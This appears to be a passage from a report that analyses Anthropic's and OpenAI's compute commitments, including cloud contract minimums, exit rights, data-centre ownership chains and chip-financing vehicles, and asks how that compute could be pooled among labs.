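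Anthropic can also cancel a tranche, or block of capacity, that Microsoft hasn't delivered under their contract. This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic has firmly promised to pay the $276.2 billion, but its suppliers have to build and hand over the capacity before they earn most of it. That commitment would give a pool a claim on computing power that partly doesn't exist yet.

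### SpaceXAI's ceiling and 90-day exit

Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed agreements for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is nearly as much as the $3.3 billion a month Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

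The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, unlike the cloud minimums. Neither company can end the agreements during their initial periods, which run until January and March 2027. After that, either can cancel with 90 days' written notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), one agreement could therefore end by early April and the other by the end of May. If either company gave notice on the earliest possible dates, Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion for December through May, or 15% of the ceiling.

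Anthropic can leave this contract more easily than any of its big cloud contracts, but it can also lose the capacity more easily. SpaceXAI trains its own models and may want the chips back, or SpaceX may find a tenant that pays more. Much of the capacity Anthropic has arranged for later won't have arrived by then. In the amended filing, Cape Fear Advisors finds $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or come with termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall before the end of September 2027.

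The 90-day exit makes these chips among the easiest to free for a pool, since Anthropic could stop paying within months. But the pool would have to sign its own contract with SpaceX to use them, and until it did, SpaceX could give them to its own lab.

### Smaller suppliers

Anthropic also has deals with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). The full list of suppliers is harder to establish because neither Anthropic nor its suppliers name everyone they deal with. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with the other companies' 2026 filings. It finds eighteen relationships, counting a company's investment in Anthropic separately from its supply contract. Only four are named in both the prospectus and the other company's filings.

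Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. CoreWeave names Anthropic as a customer in its press releases and an investor presentation, but neither company's filings identify Anthropic as a CoreWeave customer. Alphabet refers only to "a private company". So even after an unusually detailed disclosure, an outsider could not fully list the compute Anthropic might bring to a pool.

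### Is Anthropic Direct a form of ownership?

Anthropic Direct, the plan to lease chips in data centres that partners run for Anthropic alone, is meant to reduce its dependence on cloud companies. Global Data Center Hub quotes the filing as saying the strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic commits to the building and its power supply first, and to the chips later. Its models run on several kinds of chip, including AMD's GPUs, so it can choose from those that are available and good value when the building is ready.

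The first Direct site opened in 2026, and the filing lists Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations. The partnership with Macquarie and GIC should add more sites. Their jointly owned platform, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate the data centres, and its owners will put up most of the equity for each project, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. The August announcement gave no budget, capacity, locations or dates, so Theseus can't yet be counted towards Anthropic's compute.

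The chips are the largest known cost. Forlini puts the rent for Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. If the two figures describe the same leases, interest may explain much of the difference. Forlini dates Anthropic's first commitments for Direct to around 30 September 2026, but the programme must be older. Broadcom agreed in March to finance the rent on chips it leases to Anthropic, and by the end of June Anthropic had signed hundreds of billions of dollars in leases that had not yet started.

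Other companies own the chips and buildings at these sites. Anthropic's position resembles the lab's in the hypothetical dedicated-campus deal, where the lab leases particular machines and chooses what they run.

Anthropic carries several risks that would normally fall on an owner. Some of its power and data centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year and are due whether or not it uses the capacity. Some planned sites will burn natural gas to make their own electricity, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre company's power contract. It has also pledged to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

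The Broadcom leases are also shorter than the power contracts. They run for five years, so Anthropic could have to replace the chips three times during a single 20-year contract. If it stopped needing the site after the first lease, the chips would go back to their owner and Anthropic would still have to pay for power.

Transferring a Direct site to a pool would take several agreements, because the building, the chips and the power are under separate contracts, whereas cloud capacity comes as a package from one supplier.

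### Moving work between suppliers

The software that distributes Anthropic's work among chips and providers took "years of significant investment to build". Moving a model from a TPU to a Trainium chip requires different low-level code, and few companies have done the work to use so many kinds of chip at once. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors the software keeps its costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

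The software can't change what Anthropic owes. If Anthropic moved so much work from Google to SpaceXAI that it fell short of Google's minimum, it would pay SpaceXAI for the computing and Google for the shortfall. Moving work would make financial sense only if Anthropic still met its minimums, or if the other supplier were so much better that it was worth paying twice.

The other limit is a lack of spare capacity. Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. It usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter of 2026 was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of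 short-term compute* (2026). If a large supplier withdrew, the software could assign the remaining chips to the most important jobs but couldn't replace the lost ones.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft may put their own need for chips first, Forlini reports. It also warns that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, which "could inform their competitive strategies". A supplier can see how much capacity Anthropic orders and when, and might infer that a large training run is coming. Anthropic calls the relationships "multifaceted and complex", partly because all three companies also own shares in it and buy its models.

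Anthropic Direct only partly solves this problem. Google still designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases for its dedicated sites, although Anthropic no longer uses them through Google's cloud. In April Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom to take several gigawatts of newer TPUs from 2027, and it has since arranged more for 2028 to 2031. SpaceXAI, the newest of the big suppliers, is also a rival lab.

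Suppliers also depend on Anthropic, some far more than others. Cape Fear Advisors divides the yearly value of each supply commitment by the supplier's total revenue. The share is 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet, compared with 39% for Akamai and 63% for SpaceX. Nscale's contract is worth about 23 times its revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could each lose Anthropic as a customer without much damage to the whole company, but the loss would matter more to their cloud divisions. Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment to Amazon is about 19% of the unfilled orders that Amazon's cloud business had at the end of September.

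This affects how hard it would be to get each supplier to agree to a pool. Nscale or Akamai would mostly need to know that someone creditworthy will keep paying. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can do without the revenue, and might have a commercial reason to refuse if the pool would train models that compete with theirs.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports on the same prospectus put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $542 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the differences come from mixing minimum payments, ceilings, leases and estimates.

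Forlini gives the lowest total, $542–567 billion. It begins with a $417 billion deal that Anthropic supposedly signed with various providers on 31 December 2025, which is almost certainly a misreading. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments at the end of 2025 and $50.2 billion in leases that had not started. Even with no overlap, these add up to about $105 billion, a quarter of the supposed deal. Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google in March 2026, Amazon in April and SpaceXAI from May. Its financial year ends on 31 December, so the date probably comes from a heading in the accounts. The $417 billion is more likely to be the total of many separate agreements, though it isn't clear which ones.

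Forlini adds another $125–150 billion for the TPU capacity that Anthropic has arranged for 2028 to 2031. That sum is Anthropic's estimate, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations. The actual cost will depend on the price, how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, and whether certain conditions are met.

Kahn reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. The second figure is the sum of four numbers in the October filing:

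$110.0 billion + $114.5 billion + $120.5 billion + $44.9 billion = $389.9 billion

The SpaceXAI figure of $120.5 billion is a maximum, so "at least" is wrong. Without it, the minimums total $269.4 billion, the amount in Rijo's headline. Kahn's upper figure of $750 billion includes chip leases.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates from the October filing that Anthropic's commitments to suppliers total roughly $800 billion. This is plausible. Purchase commitments of $265.6 billion at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases and about $245 billion of later agreements add up to $832 billion, and the true total must be lower because the categories overlap.

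In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic published its own total for purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, including agreements signed after the end of September. The amendment of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | Reported by | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as of 2 November |
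| $389.9 billion | Kahn | Three minimums from October and SpaceXAI's ceiling |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments and the TPU estimate |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Individual contracts at face value, including ceilings |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A reader's total from the October filing |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's total of purchases and leases, as of 10 November |

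The $900.9 billion figure is the best available estimate of how much Anthropic has signed up for, because the company calculated it from contracts that nobody else can see. If that figure leaves out the TPU estimate, as Anthropic's table does, the full amount is more than $1 trillion. Only some of the agreements require payment for unused capacity, so the $900.9 billion doesn't show how much Anthropic must pay whatever happens. AIStockWire's smaller list, which gives a rough idea of the proportions, marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

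The payments also stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion, about half the total, before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Before the share sale, Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover roughly two years of payments at the initial rate. After that it will depend on revenue to make them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

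That forecast presumably assumes that Anthropic can use the chips to serve its customers. If a pool moved a large share of them to joint research, Anthropic would lose some of the revenue it needs to pay for them, while most of its minimum payments would stay the same. The pool's members would have to make up the difference or negotiate lower payments with the suppliers.

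## What has OpenAI agreed, and who owns the data centres built for it?

OpenAI has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, but outsiders know much less about its contracts than about Anthropic's because it has no public prospectus. It filed for a stock market listing confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), so the US regulator can read the draft but the public can't. In September, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not list in 2026. By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). For now, details of its contracts come from company announcements, suppliers' filings and press reports.

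### How Microsoft lost its exclusive rights

Microsoft used to have two kinds of exclusive right over OpenAI: to provide OpenAI's compute, and to offer OpenAI's models to other businesses through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave them up at different times.

Microsoft's right to supply OpenAI dates from July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). The two companies planned to develop supercomputing technology together within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. From then on, OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was able and willing to supply it with computing power.

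By late 2024 this exclusivity was holding OpenAI back. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that a lack of processing power had delayed products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. The exclusivity would have applied even to a data centre that another cloud company had found. Under an early plan for the Abilene campus, Oracle would have leased the site and passed it on to Microsoft, which would have rented it to OpenAI, Data Center Dynamics reported.

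In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could get more compute from another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, which suggests that OpenAI still needed its permission. Microsoft kept its sales right, so OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, still had to run on Azure.

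In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, as part of a wider restructuring (Microsoft, 2025). It could no longer keep OpenAI from using other suppliers, but OpenAI contracted to buy an "incremental" $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at $135 billion.

"Incremental" means that the $250 billion comes on top of earlier commitments, including a "new, large Azure commitment" from January whose size Microsoft didn't disclose. OpenAI's total commitment to Azure must therefore be higher than $250 billion. The October announcement doesn't give the number of years, the minimum annual payment or the cancellation terms.

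The October agreement also contained a compute limit. It freed Microsoft to work alone or with other partners on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work as well as people. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. These were well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. The companies didn't publish the numbers or explain how anyone would check compliance, but the agreement is an example of two AI developers restricting training compute by contract.

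The sales right ended in April 2026, and OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). Azure remains its "primary" cloud, and new products will ship there first as long as Microsoft supports what they need. The companies didn't define "first", as index.vn points out, so it could mean months of exclusivity or simply being among the first sellers. The change also removed the risk that Microsoft would sue over OpenAI's February partnership with Amazon.

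In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement didn't mention the $250 billion commitment, so it presumably still stands.

The April change makes OpenAI's compute more interchangeable. When API requests had to run on Azure, OpenAI could use chips at Oracle or CoreWeave for training or ChatGPT but not for most of its API customers. Now it could, for example, move those customers to one supplier and free another supplier's chips for a joint project with other labs. The published terms no longer give Microsoft a right to stop OpenAI from using a pool's chips.

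Microsoft may still have a claim on what the labs produce with pooled computing power. It keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although the licence is no longer exclusive. If a jointly trained model counted as OpenAI's, Microsoft might be entitled to use it, and the other labs would probably want to settle that question before contributing chips.

### The other suppliers

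After Microsoft's supply right weakened, OpenAI signed deals with several of Microsoft's competitors. The table gives the latest sum that can be established for each main supplier of computing capacity. Most are totals for multi-year contracts, and much of the capacity doesn't exist yet.

| Supplier | Sum | Capacity and period | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 4.5 gigawatts; five years from 2027 | Press reports |
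| Microsoft | $250 billion, plus earlier commitments | Not disclosed | Both companies' announcements |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion over seven years, then $100 billion more over eight | Both companies' announcements |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Three agreements from 2025 | CoreWeave's filings and announcements |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion | 750 megawatts through 2028 | Both companies' announcement, January 2026 |
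| Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Press reports |

The Oracle contract is the largest and one of the least documented. Reports of a five-year, $300 billion purchase appeared in September 2025, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). That averages $60 billion a year, more than the $50 billion OpenAI budgeted for all its compute in 2026. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* gives only $30 billion for the contract's 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, but that is probably the value of a single year at an earlier stage of the deal. Oracle announced in November 2026 that it had raised all the money it needed for its current round of building.

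OpenAI enlarged its original $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon in February 2026, index.vn reported, and Amazon promised at the same time to put as much as $50 billion into the lab. CoreWeave's first contract with OpenAI, from March 2025, was worth $11.9 billion, and the companies expanded it twice later that year, almost doubling its value. Cerebras is a smaller company that makes unusually large chips for fast inference.

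The five disclosed sums add up to about $720 billion. AIStockWire's tally of contracts at face value suggests a similar total. It attributes 89% of $1.57 trillion to OpenAI and Anthropic together, and subtracting the $671.5 billion it lists for Anthropic leaves roughly $726 billion for OpenAI. Like the larger totals for Anthropic, this figure mixes firm commitments with ceilings. Neither OpenAI nor its three largest suppliers have said publicly when either side could cancel.

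OpenAI has also agreed to deploy six gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised it. AMD sells chips rather than cloud services, so somebody has to buy and house these GPUs. That could be OpenAI, a cloud company or a special-purpose vehicle.

### Abilene, from the land to the model

OpenAI owns none of the land, buildings or chips at the Abilene campus, although it is the company most closely associated with the site. It rents computing power from Oracle, at the end of the chain of leases that starts with Lancium and Crusoe.

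Stargate doesn't own the campus either. When the programme began, OpenAI was to receive the computing power, Oracle to provide the hardware and software, and SoftBank to arrange the money. But Stargate "is not financially involved" in Abilene, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the further 4.5 gigawatts that OpenAI and Oracle planned were also outside the joint venture and didn't involve SoftBank, although OpenAI calls the locations Stargate sites. "Stargate" is now mostly a label for data centres that serve OpenAI, so a pool couldn't acquire their compute by making a deal with Stargate.

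Oracle agreed to lease the data centre for 15 years and to buy about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for it, according to DBTA, which cites the Financial Times. Oracle is Crusoe's direct customer, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*, so OpenAI may have no contract with the companies that own the buildings.

Crusoe runs the data centre complex, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025), while Oracle runs the servers as part of its cloud. Crusoe could presumably cut the power to a building, and Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access to the machines, though their contracts might not allow them to do so.

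OpenAI decides what to run on the chips at Abilene. It trained its model Astra-6 there, according to ServerNews. By March 2026, the first two buildings were handling both training and inference, according to 3DTested.

The campus grew quickly during the year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when each building started working:

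| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 megawatts | 127,000 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 megawatts | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 megawatts | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 megawatts | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |

The September 2026 row is the most reliable, because Oracle told investors that month that it had delivered six buildings and 618 megawatts to its customer. Epoch AI assumes that the last two buildings took as long to finish as an earlier one. That may be slightly optimistic, since Oracle still described the campus as almost ready in late November.

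The final figure fits the reported chip order. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s:

1,019,000 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 403,000 chips

The cost figures match less well. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site cost $31.2 billion, but Oracle reportedly planned to spend about $40 billion on chips alone.

Abilene held about 15% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. It has since added about 764,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring OpenAI's total to around 2.5 million even if no other supplier had added any.

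If OpenAI wanted to give this compute to a pool, it could start by running the pool's jobs on it, as far as its contract with Oracle permits. It would need Oracle's agreement to have the pool replace it in the contract. Oracle has 15 years of rent to pay on the buildings, so it would want to be sure the pool could pay. Lancium and Crusoe would matter less as long as Oracle remained their tenant.

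### Building and leasing in 2026

OpenAI cut its projected spending on compute through 2030 from about $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in February 2026, then raised it to about $750 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026). The trade site says OpenAI is moving away from Stargate and towards leasing capacity from cloud companies.

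OpenAI did cut back, dropping the Abilene expansion and scaling down projects in Britain and Norway. The expansion site went to Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that it will have 1.48 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With newer chips, Microsoft's two buildings would then have almost 50% more compute than OpenAI's eight next door.

But OpenAI was already renting at Abilene, so "from building to leasing" is a misleading description. The bigger change was in its place in the chain of contracts. At Abilene it buys computing from the company that leases the buildings. In Ohio it has signed the lease itself, and in Georgia it is leading the development.

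SB Energy will own the Ohio campus, which occupies the site of a former uranium processing plant. Deutscher reported that the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should arrive in 2028 and that construction should continue through 2032. The headline figure of 10 gigawatts refers to the site's new energy infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, describes the campus as an 8-gigawatt project, so the computing equipment will probably draw less than 10 gigawatts.

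OpenAI's 20-year lease will outlast several generations of chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that OpenAI will be able to upgrade the site repeatedly. OpenAI hasn't announced who will own the chips installed there. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the lease and power payments, Fortune (2026) reports, so it will have an interest in any change of tenant.

Project Camellia, near Savannah, Georgia, is the closest OpenAI has come to a site of its own. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* describes it as a data centre that OpenAI is "designing and developing". OpenAI is contracting directly with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, which will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that the planned campus has 4.4 million square feet of buildings. Constantin calls it the first site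 OpenAI has designed and led itself.

Even there, OpenAI may not end up as the owner. It promised to invest $20 billion in the county to qualify for local incentives, and the full project could cost more than $30 billion. Sachin Katti, who then ran OpenAI's compute strategy, said the company was looking for partners to help finance and build the campus and might operate part of it itself, according to 金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026). If a partner pays for the buildings and a cloud company pays for the chips, the ownership could closely resemble Abilene's. In October OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju in charge of both compute and infrastructure.

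OpenAI has not announced that it owns any large data centre or fleet of AI chips, though it may well own some equipment. It has a chip design team, but a company can design a chip and still rent the finished product. Another possible route to ownership is to place its own chips in Oracle's data centres. ServerNews reports that most of the contracts Oracle added in a recent quarter involve advance payment, customers' own hardware or something similar, but Oracle didn't say whether OpenAI was one of those customers. A lab that placed its own chips in Oracle's buildings would have a much stronger claim to them than OpenAI has to the chips at Abilene.

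### How OpenAI's position compares with Anthropic's

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's rights to leave its compute contracts than about OpenAI's. Anthropic cannot leave its three main cloud contracts unless a supplier seriously breaches one, but it will soon be able to end its large contract with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice. OpenAI's exit rights could be better or worse. Its largest suppliers probably insisted on firm commitments because they are building at great expense to serve it, but that is only an inference. None of OpenAI's large contracts is known to allow exit at such short notice.

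OpenAI also relies more heavily than Anthropic on its biggest suppliers. Oracle accounts for about 42% of the $720 billion and Microsoft for 35%. Anthropic's four largest cloud agreements total $396.7 billion, of which Google and SpaceXAI account for about 30% each, Amazon for 28% and Microsoft for 11%. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom spread its commitments further, although the chips are TPUs, which Google designs.

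OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia chips through 2025, while Anthropic already used several types. OpenAI's agreements with Amazon, AMD and Cerebras should narrow that gap as the capacity arrives. Until then, OpenAI could move its work fairly easily between Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave because they all run Nvidia hardware, but a shortage of Nvidia chips would affect all three.

Microsoft and Amazon have large contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and CoreWeave has smaller ones with both. If the two labs tried to pool their compute, each would have to negotiate with Microsoft and Amazon, which also own shares in both labs. Oracle would be the largest supplier that has a contract with only one of them.

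## What claims do lenders, investors and chip vendors have?

The company that operates a data centre often isn't the ultimate owner of the chips in it. At Lake Mariner, for example, Fluidstack operates TPUs that belong to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle. Atlas SP Partners, a finance business of the asset manager Apollo, owns that vehicle and put in $800 million of equity, according to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. Lenders have committed more than 40 times as much. If Anthropic stops paying rent, Atlas keeps only what remains after the lenders are repaid.

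### How the vehicle pays for the chips

Broadcom (2026) announced the platform in June with Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms that are also large lenders. The platform's first deal pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems.

The vehicle borrows against Anthropic's promise to pay rent for five years and buys the racks. The rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loans, so the vehicle should owe nothing by the end of the five years. The lenders pay in stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the equipment they could claim. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments over a little more than a year, which would bring the total to around $24 billion by summer 2027.

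Keeping the chips, the lease and the debt in one company makes the risk easier to judge, because lenders don't have to study the rest of Anthropic's or Broadcom's business. It also keeps the loans off both companies' balance sheets, although Anthropic still has to record the lease.

The vehicle raises its money in layers:

| Layer | Amount | Return | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
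| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Before B | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Last | No |

The B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as the maximum value of Broadcom's promise to an investor, since part of it compensates the B lenders for being later in line to be repaid.

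Most of these figures come from people who described the deal to reporters, but Broadcom's guarantee is better documented. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found that Broadcom's quarterly report states a maximum exposure of $29 billion, although the report refers to Anthropic only as "a customer".

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can either take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale raises too little to repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall.

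Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the vehicle still owed $20 billion on the A notes and $3 billion on the B notes, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The A lenders would receive the $12 billion from the sale and $8 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders and Atlas would get nothing. If the racks sold for $22 billion instead, the A lenders would get $20 billion from the sale, the B lenders would get $2 billion and Broadcom would pay nothing.

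The value of the lenders' collateral depends heavily on the chips' resale price, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that no company's filing gives one. In late 2026 lenders could probably find a new tenant for the chips quickly, because compute is scarce. But Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls sharply, which would also lower the value of used accelerators. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips, because many AI companies don't have software that runs on them.

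The buildings have separate lenders. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for these TPUs, and Google backstops Fluidstack's rent. If Fluidstack misses rent at Lake Mariner, Google can either pay it and take over the lease, or pay a termination sum that goes towards the debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

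Google has made similar promises elsewhere. The Financial Times' *Inside Google's $200bn Wall Street finance machine for Anthropic* reports guarantees for ten developments with 2.4 gigawatts of power. Google would owe up to $44 billion if all the leases failed, but it records a liability of only $815 million, presumably because it considers default unlikely. But the risks are linked, because if Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack could fall behind on rent at several sites at once.

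A default could therefore leave Broadcom with the lease on the TPUs and Google with the lease on the building around them. The organizers of a pool that relied on those chips would have to negotiate with both companies.

### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

Broadcom is also lending to Anthropic directly, under an agreement separate from its guarantee. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a quarterly fee. Under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay that fee with up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. It can't borrow cash under the contract.

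The notes carry 9% interest a year, according to Rijo, who read the filed agreement. The rate for notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period" is 13%. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either, because Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

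At 13%, the same debt would grow to about $1.90 billion in the five-year example, though the notes may fall due at another time. Even the normal rate is higher than the 8.5% that AI XPV Platform pays its least protected lenders. For Anthropic, the notes are an expensive way to delay paying rent, but they let it use chips before it has the cash to pay for them.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. A conflict could arise if Anthropic stopped paying for the chips. Broadcom might want to take them back as the lessor, but as a lender it would want to keep Anthropic in business so that it could repay the notes.

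### Signed deals and reported plans

*Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and others. In October Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion deal. If this deal came out of the same talks, the terms had changed, since the announcement names Anthropic as the only tenant and Apollo isn't among the lead financiers.

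The October deal uses a second vehicle, which will buy Broadcom accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should begin in 2027. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which ranks behind it. Broadcom has promised to support the value of the equipment up to the amount of the first-lien debt, but the announcement doesn't include that amount.

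Together, the two vehicles have about $98 billion of committed financing for Anthropic's chips. Broadcom aims to finance much more, with a goal of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for labs that include Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first deal's price of roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, that would come to $700 billion, as 张 estimates in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. Most of that financing is still only planned. The June announcement names OpenAI as a possible user of the platform but describes no lease with it.

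### Google's and Amazon's money

Google bought about $10 billion of nonvoting preferred shares in Anthropic under an agreement signed in March 2026, according to Zinner. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more through December 2030. That additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses a target. Other conditions concern Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. Anthropic had not drawn any of the $20 billion by the end of June.

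(The summary of Rijo's article says that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. That figure probably includes the $10 billion Google has already paid.)

Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at Anthropic's public offering price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) explains. Any such purchase would reduce the remaining $20 billion.

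Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June: $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion in preferred shares. It has offered another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity.

Zinner describes these as milestones that Anthropic must meet. But capefearadvisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says the money becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. If that is right and Amazon delivered chips late, Anthropic could have to wait for both the chips and the money. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, so it would end in May 2029.

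The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%. Amazon reached its limit before all its old notes had converted into shares, so $6.2 billion of them remained as interest-free loans. When they fall due, Amazon can ask for cash or subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (a set-off).

A set-off could hurt Anthropic if it were short of cash and counting on that income. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so Amazon may owe Anthropic large sums. But Amazon has a strong reason to prefer shares. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September. If these are the same notes, they were worth more than 20 times the loan that a set-off would recover.

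### Do these claims give control?

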